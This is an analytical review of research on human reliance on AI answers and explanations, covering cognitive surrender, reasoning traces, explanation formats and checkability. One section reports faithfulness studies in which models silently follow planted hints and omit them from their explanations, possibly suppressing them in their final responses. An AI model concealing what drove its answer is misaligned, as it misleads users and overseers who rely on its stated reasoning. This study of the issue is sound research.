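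That expectation would have been plausible. In July 2026 the researchers put the same six questions to three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under the paper's key, 13 of the 18 answers were acceptable. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each got five of the six, and Claude got three. All three missed Monica's car, though Claude named a different Toyota, and a participant who copied only "a Toyota" would have got the point. On the pirate ship, Claude answered that the figurehead changes from one album to the next. The key doesn't include that answer, although it may be the best one. Someone who copied any of these models would have scored at least 50%, well above the 28% that people scored alone.

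The experiments also had no condition in which the advice was usually right, so they cannot measure how well people tell good advice from bad. People who can't judge an answer about an obscure film would probably stop declining just as readily when the advice was good. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

### When the assistant is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did vary the accuracy of the advice. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which, like the sourdough question, have a tempting wrong answer. For each puzzle, participants could consult a chat assistant running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random, with a short rationale. Participants had no formal way to decline to answer a puzzle. Because the assistant's answers came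 with a rationale, these experiments do not isolate the effect of a bare answer either.

The 359 people in the main laboratory experiment consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. With access to the assistant, people solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence was not clearly lower among those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the assistant.

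Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. The 80% figure overstates how much harm the wrong answers did. On puzzles where the assistant was wrong, people consulted it and followed its answer about 42% of the time, but their accuracy was only 14 points lower than that of people working alone. So in about two thirds of the cases where they followed a wrong answer, they would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

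The same figures give a rough estimate of when deferring to an assistant helps. With an assistant that was right half the time, people solved about 51% of the puzzles, five percentage points more than without one. If they behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, access would help as long as the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time. The film tool was right only about 10% of the time, while the assistants people use every day are usually right well over 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational and may even be the best policy when the system is better than the person.

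The experiment also did not measure whether people evaluated the answers. Someone who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer without reading the rationale. The results give some indirect evidence that ability and attitude matter. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often, and people who trusted AI more followed them more often.

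In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the assistant, this raised the share of its right answers they followed from 88% to 92% and cut the share of its wrong answers they followed from 80% to 58%. Discrimination, the gap between those two shares, rose from about 8 points to about 34. This is much more encouraging than the result from the film questions, where people got money but no feedback. The experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback, but feedback also showed people that the assistant made mistakes, which payment alone could not do.

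People who got the money and feedback still did worse with a wrong assistant than alone. They solved 46% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong and 64% when they worked alone. The gap was smaller among the other participants, who solved 31% and 42%. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people who got the money and feedback did no better with the assistant (63%) than without it (64%). Each person faced only one puzzle alone, so the estimates for working alone are imprecise, but they suggest that an assistant has to be more reliable to help people who are trying hard.

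### Whether fluency made the difference

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But their experiments varied only whether an answer was available, not how fluent it was, so a clumsily written note with the same wrong answer might have had the same effect.

Researchers at Penn State found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it gave false information (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). But a conversational manner is not quite the same as fluency, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still reject a particular answer.

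## Exam problems shown with the model's reasoning

The people who answered film questions or solved puzzles saw only short explanations, but many assistants can now show much more. A reasoning model is a language model that generates a long working text, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Some products show users the whole trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. Palod and colleagues, whose measure of false trust appeared earlier, tested how traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards affect people's judgement of an answer.

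### Five versions of the same answer

The problems came from the JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam, and covered physics, chemistry and mathematics. Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates online. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

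The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the question and R1's answer. The second also saw R1's full trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace that GPT-4o-mini had written in under 250 words. For the fourth group, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an argument that the answer was correct, whether or not it was. For the fifth, V3 wrote a two-sided explanation of why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

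One problem is to evaluate the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*ˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2 from four options. The trace uses a symmetry to remove the exponential, works out the remaining integral line by line, and rechecks several times whether the symmetry applies. The summary keeps the symmetry but replaces the whole calculation with "After performing the necessary calculations". In the two-sided explanation, the case against the answer lists mistakes someone could make, such as a wrong sign that would lead to π²/4 + 2. It identifies no mistake in the solution itself, which has none. Such a list can help readers only if it is more convincing when the answer is wrong.

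This problem also allows a grounded check without integration. A plot of *x*² cos *x* between the two limits shows that it never rises above about 0.55, so the integral must be less than 1.8. The other three options are all greater than 4. Palod and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out participants working out some of the answers themselves.

### What readers accepted

| | Answer only | Trace | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
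|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Discrimination (points) | 6.2 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| False trust | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the model's trace accepted right answers nearly 15 points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong ones no more often. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw both sides did. The one-sided argument was the only format that raised acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised it by 4 points and acceptance of right answers by nearly 14. These results conflict with the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation made people better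 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

False trust was highest when readers saw only the answer, yet the researchers also write that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust in the answer-only case to readers knowing too little to judge an answer on its own, which implies that the explanations helped them.

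On one of the paper's other measures, the two-sided explanation's apparent lead over the trace comes from a calculation error. This measure combines precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, with recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, and gives more weight to precision. The published scores are 0.606 for the two-sided explanation and 0.589 for the trace, but the trace's published precision of 57.9% and recall of 76.0% give a score of 0.608.

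The main difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation was how readily people accepted answers, right or wrong. They accepted 64.5% of all answers with the trace, and 57.3% with either the two-sided explanation or a bare answer. Accepting answers more readily doesn't change overall accuracy when the assistant is right half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did here, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. Someone might still prefer to see both sides if a wrong answer would do serious harm.

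These differences are all uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. If the judgements are treated as independent, the trace's 15-point advantage in discrimination over the bare answer has a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 34 points. The four kinds of explanation combined give a discrimination of 18 points, against 6 for the bare answer, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. People accepted wrong answers at a rate 7 points lower with the two-sided explanation than with the trace, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in three. Reliably detecting a 15-point difference in discrimination would take roughly 80 people per group. The experiment therefore can't establish that explanations help, and it gives no good evidence that they harm.

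A larger experiment did find a small persuasive effect. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions about invented candidates from ratings of their education and experience. For each candidate, people made a decision, saw an AI recommendation and decided again. After 20 candidates, they also began to see a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have. From then on, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time with no reasoning shown, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. Each group made about 5,000 of these decisions, so even a four-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The reasoning could not take the personality rating into account, so much of the extra agreement was probably persuasion.

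People in all three groups still became more accurate after getting the new rating, by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude from the smaller gains that reasoning crowds out what people know. But seeing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate before they got the new rating, so they had less to gain.

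### What readers already knew

Before seeing R1's answer, participants in Palod and colleagues' study said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table gives the share of correct judgements for each of these responses.

| | Answer only | Trace | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
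| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer could compare R1's answer with their own, and they did best with no explanation. But there were few such cases. The 61.5% for the two-sided explanation, for example, fits 8 correct judgements out of 13. People who did not know the answer did slightly worse than chance when they saw only R1's answer, and better with every kind of explanation.

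Palod and colleagues write that the two-sided explanation helped most when people were not confident they could solve the problem. That holds for people who thought they might solve it with more time, but among those who could not solve it, the trace led to the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (43.9%, compared with 45.9% for the two-sided explanation). Both leads are small enough to be due to chance.

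### Another model's account

After each problem, the four groups that saw explanations said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided explanations, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

V3 wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, using the problem and R1's answer but none of R1's working. Where an argument followed the same route as R1, presumably both models had used a standard method. Participants did not know any of this, and they seem to have rated how clearly the text led to the answer, which measures whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to how R1 reached its answer.

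*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with 99 people who rated AI suggestions for news headlines. Some suggestions came with explanations that the researchers had told the model to make false. People trusted these suggestions about as much as the others when they rated them one at a time, but ranked them lower when they saw them side by side. A chat assistant normally shows one answer at a time. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also found that the formats people preferred were not the ones that best helped them find errors.

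In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of the traces may still have contained useful information about whether the answers were right. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. The published percentages imply that they found the trace unhelpful for 49 of 100 wrong answers and 38 of 100 right ones. For the summaries, the figures were 38 and 34. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the traces looked worse when the answer was wrong, and the summaries removed much of that warning. Leaving out hesitations and calculations could well have this effect.

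### Testing whether a trace is faithful

A model's trace may not be faithful, even though the model generates it before the final answer. To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes an early version of this test, from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the position and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

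In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that Palod and colleagues showed their participants also came from R1.

Young then gave a similar test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of traces that acknowledged them ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion for counting a hint as acknowledged was broader, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime. A different method of classifying the same traces gave R1 94.8%, so a single percentage is weak evidence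 of how faithful a model is in general. The rate also depended on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

People who read only the final response would have learned even less. A rough keyword search found signs of the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their responses. A simpler possibility is that final responses are short and deal with the question, so they leave out most of the trace.

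Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but otherwise faithful. They took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. For one small model and one type of hint, this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so the original text had affected those answers. They also generated many explanations for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 explanations from another small model included it nearly 90% of the time. This supports their point about incompleteness, but a user normally sees only one explanation. For hints in metadata or formatting, generating more explanations made little difference.

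Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without them. For instance, a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The paper finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful, but not entirely so. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated method that found many more cases, including traces that left out important parts of the model's decision.

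### Checking an argument whatever its origin

An unfaithful explanation can still contain an argument that a reader can check, such as the school method Claude gave for adding 36 and 59. This is also true when the answer is wrong. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The long side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

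Suppose the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies the sum without mentioning the hint. Readers can't tell from the explanation where the 32 came from, but anyone who adds the three numbers will find the error.

If an argument's premises are true and every step is valid, its conclusion is true, no matter who wrote it or why. So an argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake or a gap, but an argument for a right answer need not. This may be why V3's one-sided arguments seemed to help people judge R1's answers. People who read them accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, even though the arguments were not records of R1's reasoning.

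However, a right answer can come with a mistaken explanation, as with the billiard-ball question. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school maths problems in which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' right answers came with invalid working. In more than half of these cases, the working had no errors in format or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a reader who checked only the sums would miss the mistake. In one of the paper's illustrations, a step would be invalid if it used the number of manatees in a salt marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in a manatee, even though both are 21.

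The same researchers trained other models on problems paired with working from different problems. These models still correctly answered 82% of problems within the trained range of difficulty, mainly because they did well on the short ones, but their working was never valid. The percentages may not apply to chat assistants, which are far larger than any of these models, each of which had learned only one type of problem.

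Knowing which steps to check in a long trace is also hard. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their working and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that there might be an error. The first remark did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct. The second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the text were only partly able to identify such decisive steps.

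The model that Du and colleagues tested in reasoning mode had already settled on its wrong answer at the first step in only 12.4% of its wrong responses. In most of the others, the chance of that answer rose as the text went on, so there was often a point in the text where the reasoning went wrong. The researchers also trained a model to find decisive steps, and it did this much better in wrong responses than in right ones.

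### Which flaws people notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in explanations to see which ones people would notice. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, then an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and the reasoning behind that verdict. Some explanations were sound, while others skipped an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers also varied the tone, with words such as "might" in some versions and "definitely" in others.

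Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| | Sound | Missing step | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said there was an error | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Average agreement | 4.21 | 4.00 | 3.52 | 3.38 |
| Average trust | 3.23 | 2.86 | 2.33 | 2.22 |

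People reported an error in about two thirds of the explanations with contradictions or invented details, a rate over 50 percentage points higher than for sound explanations. For missing steps, the difference was only 24 points. The question told people to look for errors, so they would probably notice fewer in ordinary use. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating, in which case accepting the explanation was reasonable. Missing steps matter in practice because they were also the most common flaw the researchers found in explanations from six models.

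Average trust was about a point lower when the explanation contained a contradiction or an invented detail, although according to the abstract, users often equate trust with agreeing with the outcome, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. People who missed the flaw trusted the system more than those who noticed it (3.12 against 1.99). This may be because noticing an error lowered their trust, or because people who already agreed with the verdict looked less closely. The experiment can't measure overreliance in the usual sense because, although half of the verdicts contradicted the label in the researchers' dataset, a moral judgement has no answer that readers could confirm by calculation.

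A confident tone made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. The effect was largest for explanations with missing steps. The rates for the three tones average 46%, well below the 58% average for flawed explanations, so they appear to include explanations without errors. Some of the drop may therefore come from people reporting fewer errors that weren't there.

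## Visual puzzles and logic questions: when an explanation can be checked

Park and colleagues' participants noticed contradictions far more often than missing steps, so an explanation may help people catch errors only when the errors are easy enough to find. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people similar kinds of help with picture puzzles and logic questions. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, adding a language model's written explanation improved accuracy by 24 points on the logic questions but did not significantly improve it on the puzzles.

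### Three tries at each puzzle

The puzzles came from RAVEN, a collection modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows eight panels of shapes that follow hidden rules, and the solver picks the missing ninth panel from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. In one block of puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answer and a written explanation. In the other, DCNet, a network trained on RAVEN puzzles, supplied the answer, and the explanation was a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected DCNet's output.

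| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. Adding the explanation raised their confidence by only a fifth of a point and did not improve their accuracy. The rise in confidence may have little to do with fluent writing, because the figures combine written explanations with heatmaps. A third look at the puzzle might also have raised confidence by itself, and no group got a third look without an explanation.

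Explanations changed few answers. The researchers analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Their percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of these. In those cases, participants were right 70 times after seeing the AI's answer and 67 times after seeing the explanation. In the 98 cases where the AI was wrong, they were right 33 times at each stage. Participants' initial confidence mattered much more. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was 1 out of 5, and 36% of the time when it was 5.

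### Recovering from the AI's errors

In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each tried ten hard puzzles. One group had no AI help and solved 24.6%. The other four groups saw an AI's answers, which were right on six of the ten puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answers, and the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The four groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

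The paper's most quoted figures are for recovery, the share of the AI's errors that people replaced with the right answer. People shown written explanations recovered from 16.2% of errors (13 of 80), compared with 37.5% for people shown probabilities (30 of 80). Chance would produce differences this large among the four groups about one time in 18 (p = .055), which just misses the usual threshold for significance. But people shown explanations followed more of the AI's right answers, 84.2% against 75.8%, so overall accuracy was close, at about 57% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

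Even if the gap in recovery is real, the explanations may not have caused it. Cohen and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 60% by choosing puzzles separately for each group, so the explanation group saw four of Claude's errors and the probability group saw four of DCNet's. If DCNet failed on easier puzzles, people would have recovered from more of its errors whether they saw explanations or probabilities. The probabilities may also have shown the right answer as a close second choice.

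Recovery is also harder than noticing an error, because someone who realised that the AI was wrong but then chose another wrong panel would count as a failure. This probably happened often, since unaided people solved only a quarter of the puzzles.

### Logic questions from the law school test

In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, which *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also used to test ways of reducing overreliance. The AI, ChatGPT-5, again answered six of the ten correctly. One group saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5, and another saw the short human-written ones from Bansal and colleagues' earlier LSAT study.

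| | Bare answer | Model explanation | Expert explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right AI answers | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Recovered from AI errors | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

Only the people who saw the model's explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60%. They scored 24 points higher than people who saw just the answer. About 16 of those points came from following the AI more often when it was right, and 8 came from recovering more often when it was wrong. Explanations that merely persuaded people could have produced the first gain but not the second, so the second is better evidence that people were checking.

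It is also less certain, because the paper prints the same test result (H = 22.30) for recovery as for overall accuracy. This looks like a copying mistake, since the value fits accuracy well. For recovery, a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent suggests that chance would produce differences this large among the four groups about 7% of the time, close to the result for the puzzles. Comparing only the model's explanations with the bare answer gives about 1%, but that means selecting the two groups that differ most. The experiment also had no group that worked without the AI, so it cannot show whether the AI's bare answers helped or hurt.

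### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox". Cohen and colleagues wrote in its abstract that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI" without reliably improving accuracy. They reported that, on the puzzles, explanations substantially suppressed recovery from errors, while probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery. They also included the LSAT result, which does not fit the paradox.

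SmarterArticles reports in *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) that the researchers posted a revision on 18 August 2026. In it, they no longer describe a paradox, and they report no significant difference among the groups that had an AI in accuracy, recovery or agreement with right answers on the puzzles. The first abstract had also counted a policy that accepted the AI's answer when one option was clearly ahead of the rest, and otherwise kept the person's, among the interfaces that did significantly better. The revision presents the policy's 69.5% accuracy only as a benchmark, because the researchers calculated it from the probability group's answers and nobody used the policy.

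The two group experiments also give little support to the first abstract's claim that trust and perceived clarity predict performance poorly. In both, the format rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust also had the highest accuracy among the rated formats. SmarterArticles concludes that explanations reliably raise confidence, but only the 27-person experiment measured confidence.

### The cost of checking

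The leading account of why explanations help with some tasks and not others focuses on the time and effort a user needs to check an answer, which an explanation may not reduce. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) finds that sources make checking easier, while explanations may only make an answer feel complete.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a way out exists, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, the person can just check whether the path crosses a wall. A path that does cross a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out, since another path might work. Fok and Weld contrast this with highlighted words in a film review. The highlights may show what led the AI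 to call the review positive, but the reader still has to read the rest to know whether it is.

They draw on older research about groups of people. A group may need only one member who has found the right answer if that member can demonstrate it, as with a maths puzzle. An AI with a checkable explanation could help a person in the same way, even if it were wrong more often than the person, because the person would keep its good answers and reject the rest.

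Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 earlier results. They classify five sets of explanations as allowing verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough for them to do so without explanations. The pattern is neat, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing the results. One of their five successes, a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, also appears in an earlier table by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld. That table lists it among studies where the AI alone did better than the team.

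### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects people's reliance on it. They suggest that people weigh this effort against what they gain by being right, often without being aware of it. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was usually right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

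In small and medium mazes, drawing the AI's path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large ones, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The researchers had expected an effect in medium mazes too. People who saw the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") relied on wrong answers about as much as people who saw only the answer. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

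People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last study, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 2 cents more per maze for a drawn path than for written directions.

A small example shows how such a comparison could produce these results. Suppose a right answer earns 50p and the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving a large maze alone takes effort that the person would pay 30p to avoid. Checking takes 2p worth of effort for a drawn path and 10p worth for written directions. If the check reveals an error, the person solves the maze and gets it right. The table gives the average value of each choice after subtracting effort.

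| | Right answer earns 50p | Right answer earns £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | 40p | 80p |
| Solve alone | 20p | 70p |
| Check the drawn path | 42p | 92p |
| Check the written directions | 34p | 84p |

At 50p, the drawn path is worth checking but the written directions are not, so someone who has only the directions does best to accept the answer. At £1, both are worth checking. In a small maze that takes only 2p of effort to solve, solving it alone is worth 48p, so the person has no need of an explanation. In general, if the AI is right with probability *p*, a right answer is worth *v* and solving the problem alone costs *s*, checking is better than accepting when its cost *c* satisfies

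*c* < (1 − *p*)(*v* − *s*).

With the 50p reward, this limit is 4p for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 1p for one that is right 95% of the time. So as assistants improve, checks have to become cheaper for people to bother with them. Someone who stops checking may be making a sensible choice, but they will still accept every error the assistant makes.

### When more care doesn't help

Checking was unusually reliable in the maze experiments because the AI's path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong and never when it was right. Many tasks have no such sign. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Written explanations from GPT-4o did not significantly change accuracy, but people followed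 its predictions more often, whether those predictions were right or wrong. Fok and Weld's account would predict this, because a reader can confirm that a student rarely studies and still not know whether that student passed.

Higher stakes may not help in such tasks either. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of imaginary creatures, with an AI that gave no explanations and was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. Some read that the disease was life-threatening and that they could earn a £4.50 bonus, while the others read that it was mild and the bonus was £1.50. The higher-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI but made more mistakes when it was wrong.

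This seems to contradict the result with larger rewards in the mazes, though the maze participants could check a path or at least solve the maze. Johnson suggests that people may have deferred under pressure because they were unsure of their own judgement. The cost-benefit comparison allows for this, because a larger reward makes deferring more attractive to people who expect to be right less often than the AI. But an account that can explain both more and less overreliance at higher stakes requires a separate measure of how well people can check.

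People may also avoid checking an answer when it takes work to verify. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares a language model's explanations with passages retrieved from a document. The explanations made people rely more on the AI when it had synthesised its answer and checking was hard. When given the passages, people tended to reject too many answers.

### Testing the account on both tasks

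Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each right answer in all three experiments, so the size of the reward cannot explain why results differed between the puzzles and the LSAT questions. On this account, the LSAT explanations must have taken less effort to check.

That is plausible. Suppose a logic question contains the argument that opening earlier must increase a café's pastry sales, because cafés that open early sell more pastries. An explanation might be that one option weakens this argument by placing most of the early cafés near stations. The reader can check this by comparing the option with the argument. An explanation of a picture puzzle is also in words, but the reader has to turn them back into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest takes extra effort. The written maze directions may have failed for the same reason. The heatmaps were easy to look at, but they showed only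 what had influenced DCNet, so people could not use them to test its answer.

Some claims about a puzzle are still easy to check. For example, a reader can check the claim that each row gains a triangle by counting the triangles. Claude had trouble counting shapes, so the researchers added the correct numbers to its instructions for some puzzles. This may have removed errors that readers could have caught. The paper reports no measure of how long people took to check either kind of explanation, so the difference in effort is an assumption.

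The difficulty of the puzzles could also explain the low recovery rate, even if checking cost the same. In the example above, if trying to solve the problem costs 30p and succeeds only a quarter of the time, it earns 12.5p on average. Someone who found an error for free would do better to guess than to start again.

The earlier LSAT study, in which explanations brought no significant gain, is a bigger problem for the account. In the comments Bansal and colleagues sampled, only 2% of LSAT participants said they had used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking takes more effort on LSAT questions than on reviews. Fok and Weld classify those explanations as not allowing verification, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that they were too complicated. Yet Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions, and a much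 smaller one from the explanations they took from the earlier study. Both sets explained LSAT questions, so the difference between pictures and words cannot account for this. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been easier to check, but testing that would require someone to rate how checkable the explanations are before seeing how people performed.

One likely reason is that the researchers gave the models different instructions. They asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on what each answer option said and how it related to the argument, but asked Claude to explain only the option it thought best. Fok and Weld describe a similar contrast in a task where a person must find the nearest of a maze's three exits. They expect that drawing the path to the AI's chosen exit would help little, because the person would still have to work out the other two, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit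 would make the answer easy to check. They did not test this. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues formally that an ideal reasoner with all the facts of a case gains nothing from an explanation, which can only help ordinary people make better use of those facts. Comments on every option may help in this way even when the model chooses the wrong one.

The comments may also have helped students reading in a second language by briefly paraphrasing each option, whether or not the students used them to check the AI. The questions were in English, and the researchers required participants to know enough English to take part but did not test them on it.

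The probabilities also differed between tasks. DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options, while ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the task, the model, the explanations and the probabilities. To measure how much of the benefit came from being able to compare comments, a study could give one group ChatGPT-5's comments on all the options in an LSAT question and another group only its comment on the option the model chose.

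## Screening innovation proposals with written AI rationales

Unlike law school questions, many professional judgements have no answer key when the decision is due. One example is the first sift of applications to a competition, where a screener has a few minutes to decide whether a proposal deserves a closer look. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) studied this work at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology organisation that funds projects with a social purpose. Some screeners had no AI advice, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers' later account of the results is much less favourable to the rationales.

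### Two and a half minutes per proposal

MIT Solve received more than 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff normally reject about half of them at this first stage. A proposal has to meet all five of their criteria. Three are matters of fact: whether the project has at least a prototype, addresses the question the competition set, and uses technology. The other two are matters of opinion: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

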